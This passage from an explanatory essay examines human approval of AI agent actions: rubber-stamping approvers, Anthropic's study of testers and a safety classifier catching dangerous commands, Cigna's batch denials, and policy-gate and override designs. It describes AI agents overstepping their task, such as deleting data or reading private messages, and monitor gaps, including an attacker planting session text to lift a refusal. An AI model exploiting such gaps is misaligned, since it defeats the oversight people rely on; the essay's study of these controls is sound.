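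The bank's manual required all three fields to be changed, but all three people believed that changing PRINCIPAL was enough, so each looked at the form and saw what he expected. If each had had an independent 20% chance of making that error, all three would have made it less than 1% of the time. The software's warning that money was about to leave the bank did not include the amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave the bank, the warning fitted their understanding of the plan.

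Staff discovered the error the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and Furman ruled that they could. He thought it would have been nearly irrational for them to believe that a bank as sophisticated as Citibank had made such a mistake. An appeals court reversed the ruling in September 2022. According to Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), the court found plenty of red flags, including that Revlon's debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. Citibank had settled with all ten lenders by December 2022, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

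Dickinson Law also counts five publicly reported mistaken transfers since 2014, each of hundreds of millions of dollars. Banks make an enormous number of transfers, and nobody publishes the errors that checkers stopped, so five failures do not show that such checks are useless. In the Citibank case, a fourth approver with the same belief about the form would probably have approved the transfer too. Someone who compared the outgoing amount with the $7.8 million due to the lenders would have seen the mistake at once, without knowing anything about the three fields.

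### Making approvals more independent

The shop can apply this to its own deletion by having each approver check something different, using a source the agent did not write. The engineer could restore the 10:00 backup on a test server while the manager compares the number of orders in the backup with the number in the sales system. If the approval form requires each of them to enter a figure that isn't in the agent's summary, neither can complete it just by agreeing with the summary. Both should add their findings to the shared evidence file before anyone votes.

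The votes should stay hidden until both are in, so that the manager cannot defer to the engineer's approval. This works only if the software asks both at the same time. If it asks the manager only after the engineer has approved, she can infer that approval from the request. Asking both at once means the shop would lose the time it saves by not asking the manager when the engineer refuses. That loss is acceptable for a deletion but probably not for small refunds.

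The officials in Schikora's experiment also voted separately at first, and the pairs still ended up more corrupt than officials acting alone, so the shop needs a rule for what happens after the votes are revealed. It could keep the first votes on record and let an approver withdraw a refusal only after someone has added new evidence to the file. A colleague could then still correct an approver's misunderstanding, but could not get a refusal withdrawn through a private chat alone.

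Different expertise can matter more than the number of approvers. Suppose half of the harmful deletions have a technical fault, such as a broken backup, and half have a commercial one, such as erasing gift vouchers that customers have not yet spent. The engineer misses 10% of the technical faults and 80% of the commercial ones, while the manager misses 80% of the technical faults and 10% of the commercial ones. If both must approve, a harmful deletion of either kind gets through 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of the time. Two engineers, even if their mistakes were independent, would let through 1% of the technical faults but 64% of the commercial ones, or about 33% overall.

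This advantage disappears if two managers can outvote the engineer, so a rule that relies on different expertise needs a veto, meaning that one refusal ends the request. If the action runs at the second approval, a harmful request then gets through only when the first two people to answer both miss the harm. With independent reviewers, that happens 4% of the time, whether the group has three members or ten. The shop still does not have to wait for anyone who is on holiday.

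A veto blocks more sound requests. One of the first two people to answer would refuse about 10% of them, whereas fewer than 1% would be blocked if two of three people had to approve and nobody had a veto. With only a few database deletions a year, the shop can manage a second look at one in ten. For hundreds of refunds a day, a single approver would work better, together with the running total that limits how much a mistaken approval can cost.

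## When approvers stop examining requests

An approver is useful only if she examines the request. Suppose a support manager at the shop has to approve every refund over $50. In her first week, she opens each customer's order before deciding. Three months later, she presses "approve" as soon as a request appears, because nearly all the earlier ones were fine. Her approval has become a rubber stamp, meaning she would give it whatever the request contained.

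Fast decisions and a long run of approvals don't prove that an approver has stopped examining requests. A careful approver may accept a hundred requests in a row because all of them are sound. Occasional refusals don't prove that the approver is examining requests either, since someone careless may refuse a few at random to look diligent.

### Why the approval rate is a poor measure

Suppose the shop's agents make 10,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful. One reviewer catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 2% of the harmless ones. Another refuses 3% of all requests at random.

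| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 10 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| Sound requests approved | 9,702 of 9,900 | 9,603 of 9,900 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Harmful requests among those refused | 31% | 1% |

A manager who sees only the approval rate can't tell the careful reviewer from the random one. A better measure is the catch rate minus the share of sound requests the reviewer refuses. It is 88 percentage points for the careful reviewer, and zero for both the random one and someone who refuses everything.

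The shop seldom knows which requests were harmful. It can start by checking the refusals, since there are only about 300. If almost none of the refused requests turn out to be harmful, the reviewer may be guessing. To find out what she misses, somebody has to recheck a sample of what she approved. A sample of 300 approvals should include about three harmful requests for the random reviewer and probably none for the careful one.

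### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97% and announced that a classifier would replace most of the prompts by default on several of the company's plans from August 2026. The classifier is a language model that reads the user's messages and the proposed command, and blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

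Either reviewer in the table could have a 97% approval rate, and Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. To measure how often people catch dangerous ones, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so an approval did no damage.

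The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number that only one of the two caught, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, or about 5%. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

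If two approvers each caught 13.6% and their errors were independent, together they would catch about 25%. Matching the classifier would take about 15 such people, and more if their errors coincided. A single tester's 13.6% is also well below the 25% that the shop's review of database changes needs to break even.

Anthropic had an interest in these numbers because it was justifying a change to its own product, and the change had commercial benefits. It says business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Sampling error is a minor concern, because with 1,053 testers the true rate for people like these is probably between 12% and 16%. A bigger concern is whether the result carries over to other people and other requests.

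The testers were not working on their own projects. Someone who thinks an environment is disposable has little reason to refuse a command that would wipe it, so developers with their own work at stake might examine requests more closely. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which would normally make people more careful.

The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between the testers. Those who click fastest see the most prompts, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic does not say how many testers were in each group.

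The comparison also doesn't count wrong refusals, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic reported some wrong refusals in an earlier post. On 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, so it doesn't simply block everything. But it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic warned then that the classifier was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and it still recommends that people review changes to those systems themselves.

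That advice matters for shared approval because the study tested a different situation. Each tester decided alone on one command in a stream of routine ones. Two engineers asked to approve deleting the shop's live database know at once that the request is unusual. They would probably do better than 13.6%, but the study can't show by how much.

Outside reactions have dealt mostly with the classifier. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, accepts that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he also points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test by researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich in which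 an earlier version of auto mode let many risky actions through, partly because it did not check edits to files inside the project. Neither article repeated the experiment on people, so the 13.6% figure comes only from Anthropic's study.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only sessions from users who had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

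These were real users doing their own work, which answers one objection to the experiment. But the users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the kind of work they gave the agent. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions only. Suppose the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then have appeared in 0.063% of manual sessions and 0.072% of auto-mode sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer. The post does not give the flagging rates, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

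### Why attention fades

Approvers probably stop examining requests partly because harmful ones are rare. Psychologists who study visual search have found that people looking for rare targets, such as weapons in airport luggage, give up sooner and miss them more often. An approver who sees one harmful request in a hundred is in a similar position, although reading a command is different from scanning a picture.

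Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because overreaching actions were common in Yan's simulation and participants still approved many of them.

Habituation may also matter. People respond less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequences, and permission prompts look much alike. After enough of them, a person can approve a command before reading it. This would fit the decline over a session in Anthropic's study.

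Approvers also have some reason to trust a system that is usually right. A legal commentary on Mondaq argues that automation bias is a predictable response to real reliability and that training memos will not cure it. When a system is right 99.7% of the time, doubting any one output can feel irrational, and colleagues may see the doubter as a source of friction. Suppose the support manager spent 15 minutes checking each of 1,000 requests, three of which were wrong. Even if she found all three, she would spend about 83 hours per error. The company might happily pay for that if each error cost $100,000, but she would have the tedious job of checking the 997 requests that were fine.

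### Forty-eight seconds per review

Often she does not have 15 minutes. The time available for each review depends on three numbers:

time per review = reviewer time ÷ (requests × approvals per request)

Suppose the shop's agents make 300 requests a day, each request needs two approvals, and the approvers have a combined eight hours a day for reviews. That is 28,800 seconds for 600 reviews, or 48 seconds each if nobody takes a break. In that time, an approver has to open the request, understand it, check whatever needs checking and record a decision.

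If the shop required one approval instead of two, each review could last 96 seconds. Requiring a second approval without adding reviewer hours halves that time. Two independent reviewers who each catch 55% of bad requests together catch about 80%. If one reviewer with the full 96 seconds would catch 80%, and two with half that time would each catch less than 55%, the shop would be safer requiring one approval.

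Giving all 300 requests two 15-minute reviews would take 150 hours a day. The shop could instead reserve two full reviews for, say, ten requests. Those would take five of the eight hours, leaving 37 seconds for a single review of each of the other 290. Most of those 290 should not go to a person.

### Code review after a productivity target

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies an unnamed mid-sized software company where requests for review grew faster than the number of reviewers. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of new pull requests to AI.

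The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and review changed in character:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
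| Automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Among pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with a comment fell from about 44% to 31%.

A reviewer may read a change closely and approve it without comment because they have nothing to add. But with twice as many silent approvals, each probably got less attention than before. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which looks like slightly stricter review, so a manager who watched only that figure would have had no warning.

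The thinner review had no visible effect on quality. The share of changes that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people no longer did, or the comments had seldom prevented serious faults. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss outages and long-term maintenance problems. The measures are also of little use for judging actions like the shop's database deletion, because a team can reverse a faulty code change after it notices the fault.

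### Cigna's batches of denials

At the software company, reviews became less thorough as the workload grew. At Cigna, an American health insurer, the process was designed for rapid sign-off, according to ProPublica. Many US states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of conditions for which the company would cover the test or procedure. If the diagnosis was not on the list, Cigna's doctors signed the denial in a batch with others, without opening the patient's file, former employees said, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

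Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors made more than 300,000 such denials in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many of these cases they had handled.

The doctors were approving refusals to pay, so careless sign-off harmed patients with valid claims. One patient, Nick van Terheyden, received a letter in which a Cigna doctor called his $350 blood test "not medically necessary". He appealed and lost, then went to an outside reviewer, who found the test justified. Cigna eventually paid. Few patients go that far, and one company document estimated that only 5% would appeal. An approver who hears about so few of her mistakes may believe she rarely makes them.

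Cigna calls ProPublica's report riddled with errors. It says the process, known as PxDx, covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, applies only after treatment, and matches codes without algorithms or artificial intelligence. Cigna also says it automatically pays 94% of PxDx claims and that medical directors review those whose codes do not match. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company says a physician receives no more than 50 of these claims at a time and reviews each individually.

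The 94% approval rate covers claims that the software paid without involving a doctor, but the dispute is about how doctors treated the other 6%. Cigna did not say in its reply how long a doctor spends on each of those claims.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and Cigna (2025) denied in court that its decisions about the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California partly sided with the company in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The court found, on Cigna's uncontradicted evidence, that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx. According to Courthouse News, the court also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money.

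Judge Dale Drozd let some plaintiffs argue that Cigna had breached its duty to them. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna read this as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", in the judge's words (quoted in Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). He found that this reading conflicted with the plan's plain language. At that stage the judge had to accept most of the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so his order doesn't establish how the doctors worked.

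On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of three million people, according to Hoff (2026), *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) gives 30 November 2027 as the trial date in California and mentions a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut.

### What might keep approvers attentive

Sending people fewer requests gives them more time for each one and less reason to switch the checks off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Fewer requests would probably not be enough, though, because the testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The remaining requests should also look different from routine ones and contain what an approver needs to judge them.

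One option is to ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each command. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single permission prompts. This suggests that people engage more with plans, which are rarer and explain what the agent is trying to achieve. It doesn't mean that they catch more harm, since a user may reject a plan because she prefers a different design. Nobody has published how often users catch dangerous steps hidden in plans.

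When people approve a whole plan, each decision also matters more. If the shop's agent needs 40 commands to repair the database, one careless approval could release all 40. The gate should therefore hold any command that departs from the plan, and the deletion could still need its own approval.

An organisation can measure its approvers' catch rate with seeded tests, which are harmless requests made to look harmful and placed among the real ones. Anthropic's study was in effect a very large seeded test. The shop could have its approval software occasionally insert a request to delete a database that has no backup, or to refund a customer who never placed an order. These test requests must have no connection to the live system, so that nothing happens if somebody approves one.

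A few tests give only a rough estimate of one approver's catch rate. If she catches ten out of 20, her true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. At two tests a month, even that estimate takes ten months, so a small company would do better to pool the results for all its approvers. It should also track how many sound requests they refuse, since anyone can pass the tests by refusing everything. If both approvers get the same test and the software records their votes separately, the company can see how often both miss it, which it can't work out from their individual catch rates.

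The tests also have to resemble real mistakes. A command to erase everything is easier to spot than a long repair plan that leaves out the table of gift vouchers. The shop could base its tests on errors its agents have made.

It is less certain whether regular tests make people more attentive. Airports run similar tests, using software to add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If people miss suspicious requests partly because they are rare, making them more common should help. But Anthropic's testers each saw only one dangerous prompt, so their results don't show whether people improve with repeated testing. The Mondaq commentary recommends random manual checks outside the normal queue, so that reviewers can't predict which outputs will get a closer look. These checks could also find real harmful requests that don't resemble any of the tests.

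Limiting workload would protect the time a review needs. He and colleagues advise companies to plan review capacity as carefully as they plan coding. They suggest setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without human review. The shop might send each approver no more than 20 requests a shift and pass the rest to a colleague or hold them until the next day. Letting requests above the limit run automatically would defeat the purpose.

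Anthropic found that approvers caught less after 50 prompts, which gives some support for limiting how many requests a person reviews before taking a break. The right limit for other work is unknown, as is how long a break people need. An organisation that sets a limit should also avoid rewarding approvers for speed. A monthly scorecard of cases cleared, like the one Cigna reportedly sent its doctors, encourages them to hurry.

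The case for written reasons is weaker, because they are easier to fake than a required figure from outside the agent's summary. Explaining why a deletion is safe might make the engineer think about the backup, and would give an auditor something to check. But she may paste the same sentence each time or have a language model write it. Van Terheyden's letter contained a reason and a doctor's signature, and neither showed that anybody had considered his case.

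If refusing a request requires a paragraph of explanation and approving it takes one click, a busy approver has an incentive to approve. For the most serious actions, both decisions should take about the same effort.

### Accountability without control

Someone might argue that an approver who almost never refuses a request still provides accountability. Her name is on the record, so investigators know whom to ask. She has a reason to take care, because she may have to explain her decision. A dishonest colleague also has to reckon with a second person who might notice.

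This argument has some merit, especially for repeated theft, but the prospect of blame makes people more careful only if they are able to take care. An approver who has 48 seconds to review a request involving an unfamiliar database, while a manager waits for the order page to come back, can't be much more careful just because she is warned that she will be responsible for the result.

Dan Leiva, who advises companies on AI, argues in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that a company should name the person responsible for a decision and give that person the authority to stop the process without penalty. Otherwise nobody will stop it. The Mondaq commentary adds that a doctor or lawyer who habitually defers to an agent may struggle to defend her conduct after the agent causes harm. By signing off for the company, she takes on a liability that she had little chance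 of avoiding.

Suppose an approver at the shop misses a harmful request after a long session, and seeded tests show that her colleagues miss 95% of similar requests in the same conditions. Disciplining her would punish a mistake nearly all of them would have made, and replacing her would change almost nothing. The manager who assigned 600 reviews a day to eight hours of reviewer time had far more control over the outcome, so the manager should be held accountable for it.

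This argument does not excuse an approver who had the time and evidence to examine a request but didn't. To tell whether she had both, the shop can record how many requests she handled that day, how long this one was open, what evidence she could see, and whether anyone had pressed her to approve. If the shop only wants a named contact for an action it can reverse, it can put the action in the notify tier instead of requiring approval.

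## How approvals combine with policy gates

Suppose the shop's policy gate blocks the agent from deleting the orders database, but the database engineer and the sales manager both approve the deletion. Whether it runs depends on how the shop has combined the gate with human approval.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | The action runs if | The shop's deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | The gate allows it and enough people approve it | The gate checks the backup, and the engineer and the manager approve; a refusal by the gate or by either of them stops the deletion |
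| Referral | The gate allows it, or the gate returns "ask" and enough people approve | The gate holds every live deletion, and the engineer and the manager decide |
| Approvals as a fact | The gate's rule is met, and approvals are one of its conditions | The gate allows the deletion if two approvals are present and the newest backup is later than the newest order |
| Override | The gate allows it, or the gate refuses and enough people lift the refusal | The gate refuses because the backup is old, and the engineer and the manager can delete the database anyway |

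If an action needs approval and must also pass the gate, approvals can never release anything the gate has blocked. HashiCorp, an American software company, documented such an arrangement in 2022 for Terraform, its tool for creating and changing servers and databases from definition files. Terraform plans a change and checks it against the company's strictest rules, and somebody can confirm the plan only if it passes. Running the gate first saves people from reviewing requests that it would block anyway. The gate still has to repeat its backup check just before the deletion.

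Under referral, the gate determines which requests people see but does not limit what they decide. If the engineer and the manager approve a deletion when there is no working backup, nothing else stops it.

When a gate checks approvals as one of its inputs, the gate still makes the final decision. The payment tool in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, for example, counts valid signatures before it pays. One rule can then require one approval for an $800 refund and two for an $8,000 refund, while keeping other conditions that no number of approvals can replace. A rule that requires "a fresh backup *and* two approvals" before deleting orders keeps the backup mandatory, but changing "and" to "or" would let two people override that requirement and delete orders that nobody has backed up.

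An override resembles referral, because in both cases people can release an action that the gate did not allow. But people who override a refusal do so despite a stated objection, such as "the newest backup is 26 hours old", and they usually need a special permission.

### When rules conflict

A single request often matches several rules. For example, the shop might allow its repair agent to run database commands, require approval for deletions, and deny deletions while the order page is open to customers. A deletion requested while the page is open matches all three rules.

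Policy gates usually apply deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. The gate refuses the deletion while the order page is open and refers it to people for approval once the page is closed. An administrator can then add an allow rule without accidentally overriding a deny rule elsewhere in the list. Yan's proxy applies rules in this sequence.

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, by Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) at the agent software company SuperAgentX AI, uses the same order, but only to settle ties between matching rules of equal priority. Its outcomes are Deny, Approve and Allow, where Approve means that the action waits for a person. The system compares priorities first, so an "allow" rule with priority 100 beats a "deny" rule with priority 50. This makes it easy to write narrow exemptions, but one badly numbered rule can also undo a refusal. If the shop used such a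 system, it would have to restrict who can set priorities as carefully as it restricts who can write rules.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a different order. Its "approval gate" applies deny rules, then allow rules, and sends people only the actions that neither covers. This reduces the number of prompts, as intended. In the shop, however, the general permission to run database commands would let the deletion run before anybody saw it. To prevent this, every allow rule would have to exclude the actions that people should review.

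Systems also differ in how they handle an action that no rule matches. Raghav and colleagues' architecture refuses it, while Yan's proxy and Huang and Zhou's gate refer it to people. Suppose the shop's database supplier adds a tool called "purge archive" that no rule mentions. Refusing it by default may block useful work until somebody writes a rule. If the system refers it to people instead, work can continue, but approvers get one more prompt on top of those they already see and must notice that the tool is new.

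### Refusals that people can lift

Sentinel, HashiCorp's system for writing policies as code, makes it explicit which refusals people may lift. HashiCorp's older guide for Nomad, its software for scheduling programs across servers, lists three enforcement levels:

| Level | What happens when a policy fails | A possible use at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The system issues a warning | The deletion falls outside maintenance hours |
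| Soft-mandatory | The system blocks the operation unless somebody overrides the policy | The newest backup is more than an hour old |
| Hard-mandatory | The system blocks the operation | There is no backup |

Overriding a soft-mandatory refusal requires a separate permission, so an engineer who can propose a change can't necessarily force it through. HashiCorp's Terraform allows the override only if no hard-mandatory policy has failed, so the engineer never has to decide whether to excuse an old backup on a request that a stricter rule blocks anyway.

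According to HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels*, operators set a policy's enforcement level when they deploy it, not in the policy itself. The shop could introduce its backup rule as advisory, see how often it flags sound requests, and make it mandatory later without rewriting it. But someone who can change the level can also turn a firm refusal into a warning without changing the rule's text, so an auditor has to check both the level and the text.

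*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies five outcomes for a gate: allow the action, deny it, modify it, pause it for human approval ("step-up"), or defer it until missing or conflicting information is resolved. Deferral would suit a deletion when the gate cannot reach the backup system to check whether the latest backup succeeded. A person's guess would add little, and waiting a few minutes might settle the question.

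If the gate modifies an action that people must approve, it should make its changes first and show the approvers the result, because their approval covers only the exact action they saw.

Errico's specification and Raghav and colleagues' architecture treat deletion in production databases differently. Errico lists dropping a production database as a forbidden action, which the gate blocks whatever the context, even when, in his example, an attacker claims that the chief executive urgently needs it done. Raghav and colleagues' sample policy sends deletion in a production database to an administrator for approval. It specifies the approver's role but does not require a second person.

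Neither choice is right for every organisation. A company whose agents never have a good reason to delete a live database loses nothing by forbidding it. But the shop occasionally needs to rebuild its database, and under a complete ban an engineer would have to do that by hand, possibly without any checks from the gate.

Errico's specification also includes a milder refusal, in which the gate denies an action by default but may allow it, or ask a person, if the session shows that the user wanted it. His example is an agent deleting records after its user has asked it to clean up her test data. This is close to a soft-mandatory policy, except that the gate itself may lift the refusal. An attacker who can plant text in the session might therefore be able to make it look as if the user wanted the action.

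In Claude Code's auto mode, approval can override some refusals but not others. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user for approval. But Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, including sending code or secrets outside the organisation, and companies can add their own "hard deny" rules. No approval within auto mode overrides these refusals. A user who wants the action has to leave auto mode or run the command herself, so the refusals prevent the action only to the extent that the organisation controls those two routes.

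Auto mode also returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Repeated blocks may mean that the classifier has misunderstood the task, which is a reason to switch. But they may also mean that the agent keeps trying dangerous things, and the switch then makes the user the main check on those actions. For an agent that works overnight on the shop's live systems, stopping the session and leaving a report would be safer.

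### When a check is unavailable

If the shop's gate crashes, the shop can block every action, run every action unchecked, or refer every action to people. Errico's specification forbids any mode that bypasses the policy check, and in his gateway design tool calls fail whenever the gateway is down. (For a gate built into the agent's own software, he describes letting actions through as possible but advises against it, which is hard to reconcile with the general rule.)

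Yan's proxy refers an action to the user when its classifier fails or returns an invalid answer. That works for an occasional error, but during a long outage the shop's approvers would get a prompt every time the agent tried to read a log. They already had only 48 seconds for each review in the earlier example, and the engineers among them would be busy repairing the gate. Allowing a short, fixed list of harmless reads to continue without the classifier and blocking everything else would put less strain on them.

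HashiCorp's *Sentinel Policy Check is hard failed on Soft mandatory Policies* explains that users can override a soft-mandatory policy when it refuses a change, but not when the policy itself has an error, such as faulty syntax or a missing library. Users can see which rule a refused change broke, but after an error they don't know what the check would have found, so it is reasonable to block the override even though the change could be sound.

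Errico recommends refusing an action if approvers do not answer within a time limit. For deferred actions, he requires refusal as the default. Later steps that need a deferred action's result must also wait, but unrelated steps may continue. If the gate defers the shop's deletion, for example, the agent can keep reading logs but can't start the rebuild. The gate refuses further actions once too many are waiting.

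The arrangements also fail in different ways. If both checks must agree, an outage of either stops the deletion. If the gate's rule checks for approvals, the gate also needs access to the approval records, and it should treat any approval it cannot verify as absent. If the gate is down, referral can continue only if the shop sends every action to people, which brings back the excessive number of prompts.

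### What the tester data imply

Because Anthropic's 1,053 testers and its classifier judged the same dangerous commands, the counts allow a rough comparison of arrangements:

| Arrangement | Dangerous commands that run | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 116 | 11.0% |
| Testers alone | 910 | 86.4% |
| Both must agree | 110 | 10.4% |
| Testers can release every command the classifier blocks | 916 | 87.0% |

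The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of those, so 110 would still run if both had to approve. Adding a person to this classifier therefore stopped less than one percentage point more of the dangerous commands. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have refused 13.6% of the 116, or about 16. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, so some commands were probably hard for both to recognise as dangerous.

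If the testers could override the classifier's blocks, the 800 blocked commands that they approved would run along with the 116 that the classifier allowed. The total of 916 is six more than would run with the testers alone. The testers refused those six commands but the classifier allowed them, and with an override the testers would review only the commands that the classifier blocked.

For independent errors, let *g* be the share of harmful requests that the gate misses and *h* the share that people approve. Then

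share that runs if both must agree = *g* × *h*

share that runs if people can release refusals = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *h*

The second figure is never smaller than *g* or *h*. If people consider every refusal, an override stops no more harmful actions than the gate alone or the people alone would, and usually fewer. Referral gives the same result if the gate returns "ask" for everything it would otherwise refuse. Fewer harmful actions get through if nobody asks to override most of the refusals, because those refusals stand.

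Requiring two people to approve a blocked command helps much more if they are careful. The testers approved 85.4% of the commands that the classifier blocked. If two such people decided independently, they would release about 73% of the blocked commands, and 799 of all 1,053 commands (76%) would run. If each of the two caught 80% of harmful requests, they would release about 37 blocked commands, and 153 of the 1,053 (15%) would run.

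All these figures depend on people making the same decisions after seeing a refusal. The testers never saw one, since the dangerous command appeared in an ordinary prompt. A message that the classifier had blocked a command as destructive might make people examine the command more closely, particularly if such messages were rare, and they would then release fewer than 800 commands.

A refusal could also make people less careful. An engineer who has seen the gate block a dozen harmless commands may take the next refusal for another false alarm. The person asking for an override usually wants to finish a task and may make a persuasive case, which the agent itself may have written. An approver may also assume that a truly dangerous request would not have reached her.

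The table also leaves out the useful actions that each arrangement would block.

### Yan's comparison of three permission designs

Yan's August 2026 experiment compared the standing rules with two other arrangements. Yan recruited 113 US adults from outside the software industry through a commercial testing service. Of the 18 actions in the simulated day, 11 were part of the user's task. The other seven went beyond it and included buying $12 travel insurance, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading bank transactions and private messages, and announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

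One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had judged each action in advance, allowing eight automatically and referring ten to the participant. A third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five actions outside those categories ran automatically for this group.

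| | Approved every action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreaching actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with model review, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the required actions went ahead in every group. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts, but Yan found no reliable time saving.

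The rules seldom determined whether an action ran. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Of the 245 overreaching actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 went to the participants, who refused 66 and approved 133. Those 133 made up 90% of the overreaching actions that ran.

Every action that read private data in the simulation was overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked nothing useful. Only ten of the 35 participants chose it, and 23 chose "ask". Their choice is understandable, since they did not know which actions would come up that day. But some also approved actions they had ruled out shortly before. In 56 cases, a participant answered "never" to a preliminary question about an action and later received a prompt for it, and in 24 of those cases the participant let it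 run.

It is less clear why people with standing rules approved more of what they saw. Participants who chose "never" saw no prompts in that category, so those who did see prompts may have been more permissive to begin with. This cannot be the whole explanation, because this group let 60% of overreaching actions run, counting automatic decisions, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything. Setting rules may have made people feel protected, or a prompt that followed from their own rule may have felt like a formality, but the experiment tested neither idea. All three groups reported feeling similarly in control.

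A gate's accuracy can matter little when the gate refers actions to a person instead of refusing them. In the group with model review, the model referred all seven overreaching actions, yet 46% of them ran because participants approved them. If the model had refused everything it referred, it would have blocked all the overreach, but also three actions that the user's task required, including booking a $35 ride to the airport.

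Overreach in this study means going beyond the task, which is not always harmful. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which a real user might have welcomed. In each group, between 84% and 100% of participants who received a prompt for the call approved it. Even without that call, participants approved a larger share of overreaching prompts when they had set rules (61%) than when they decided everything (32%).

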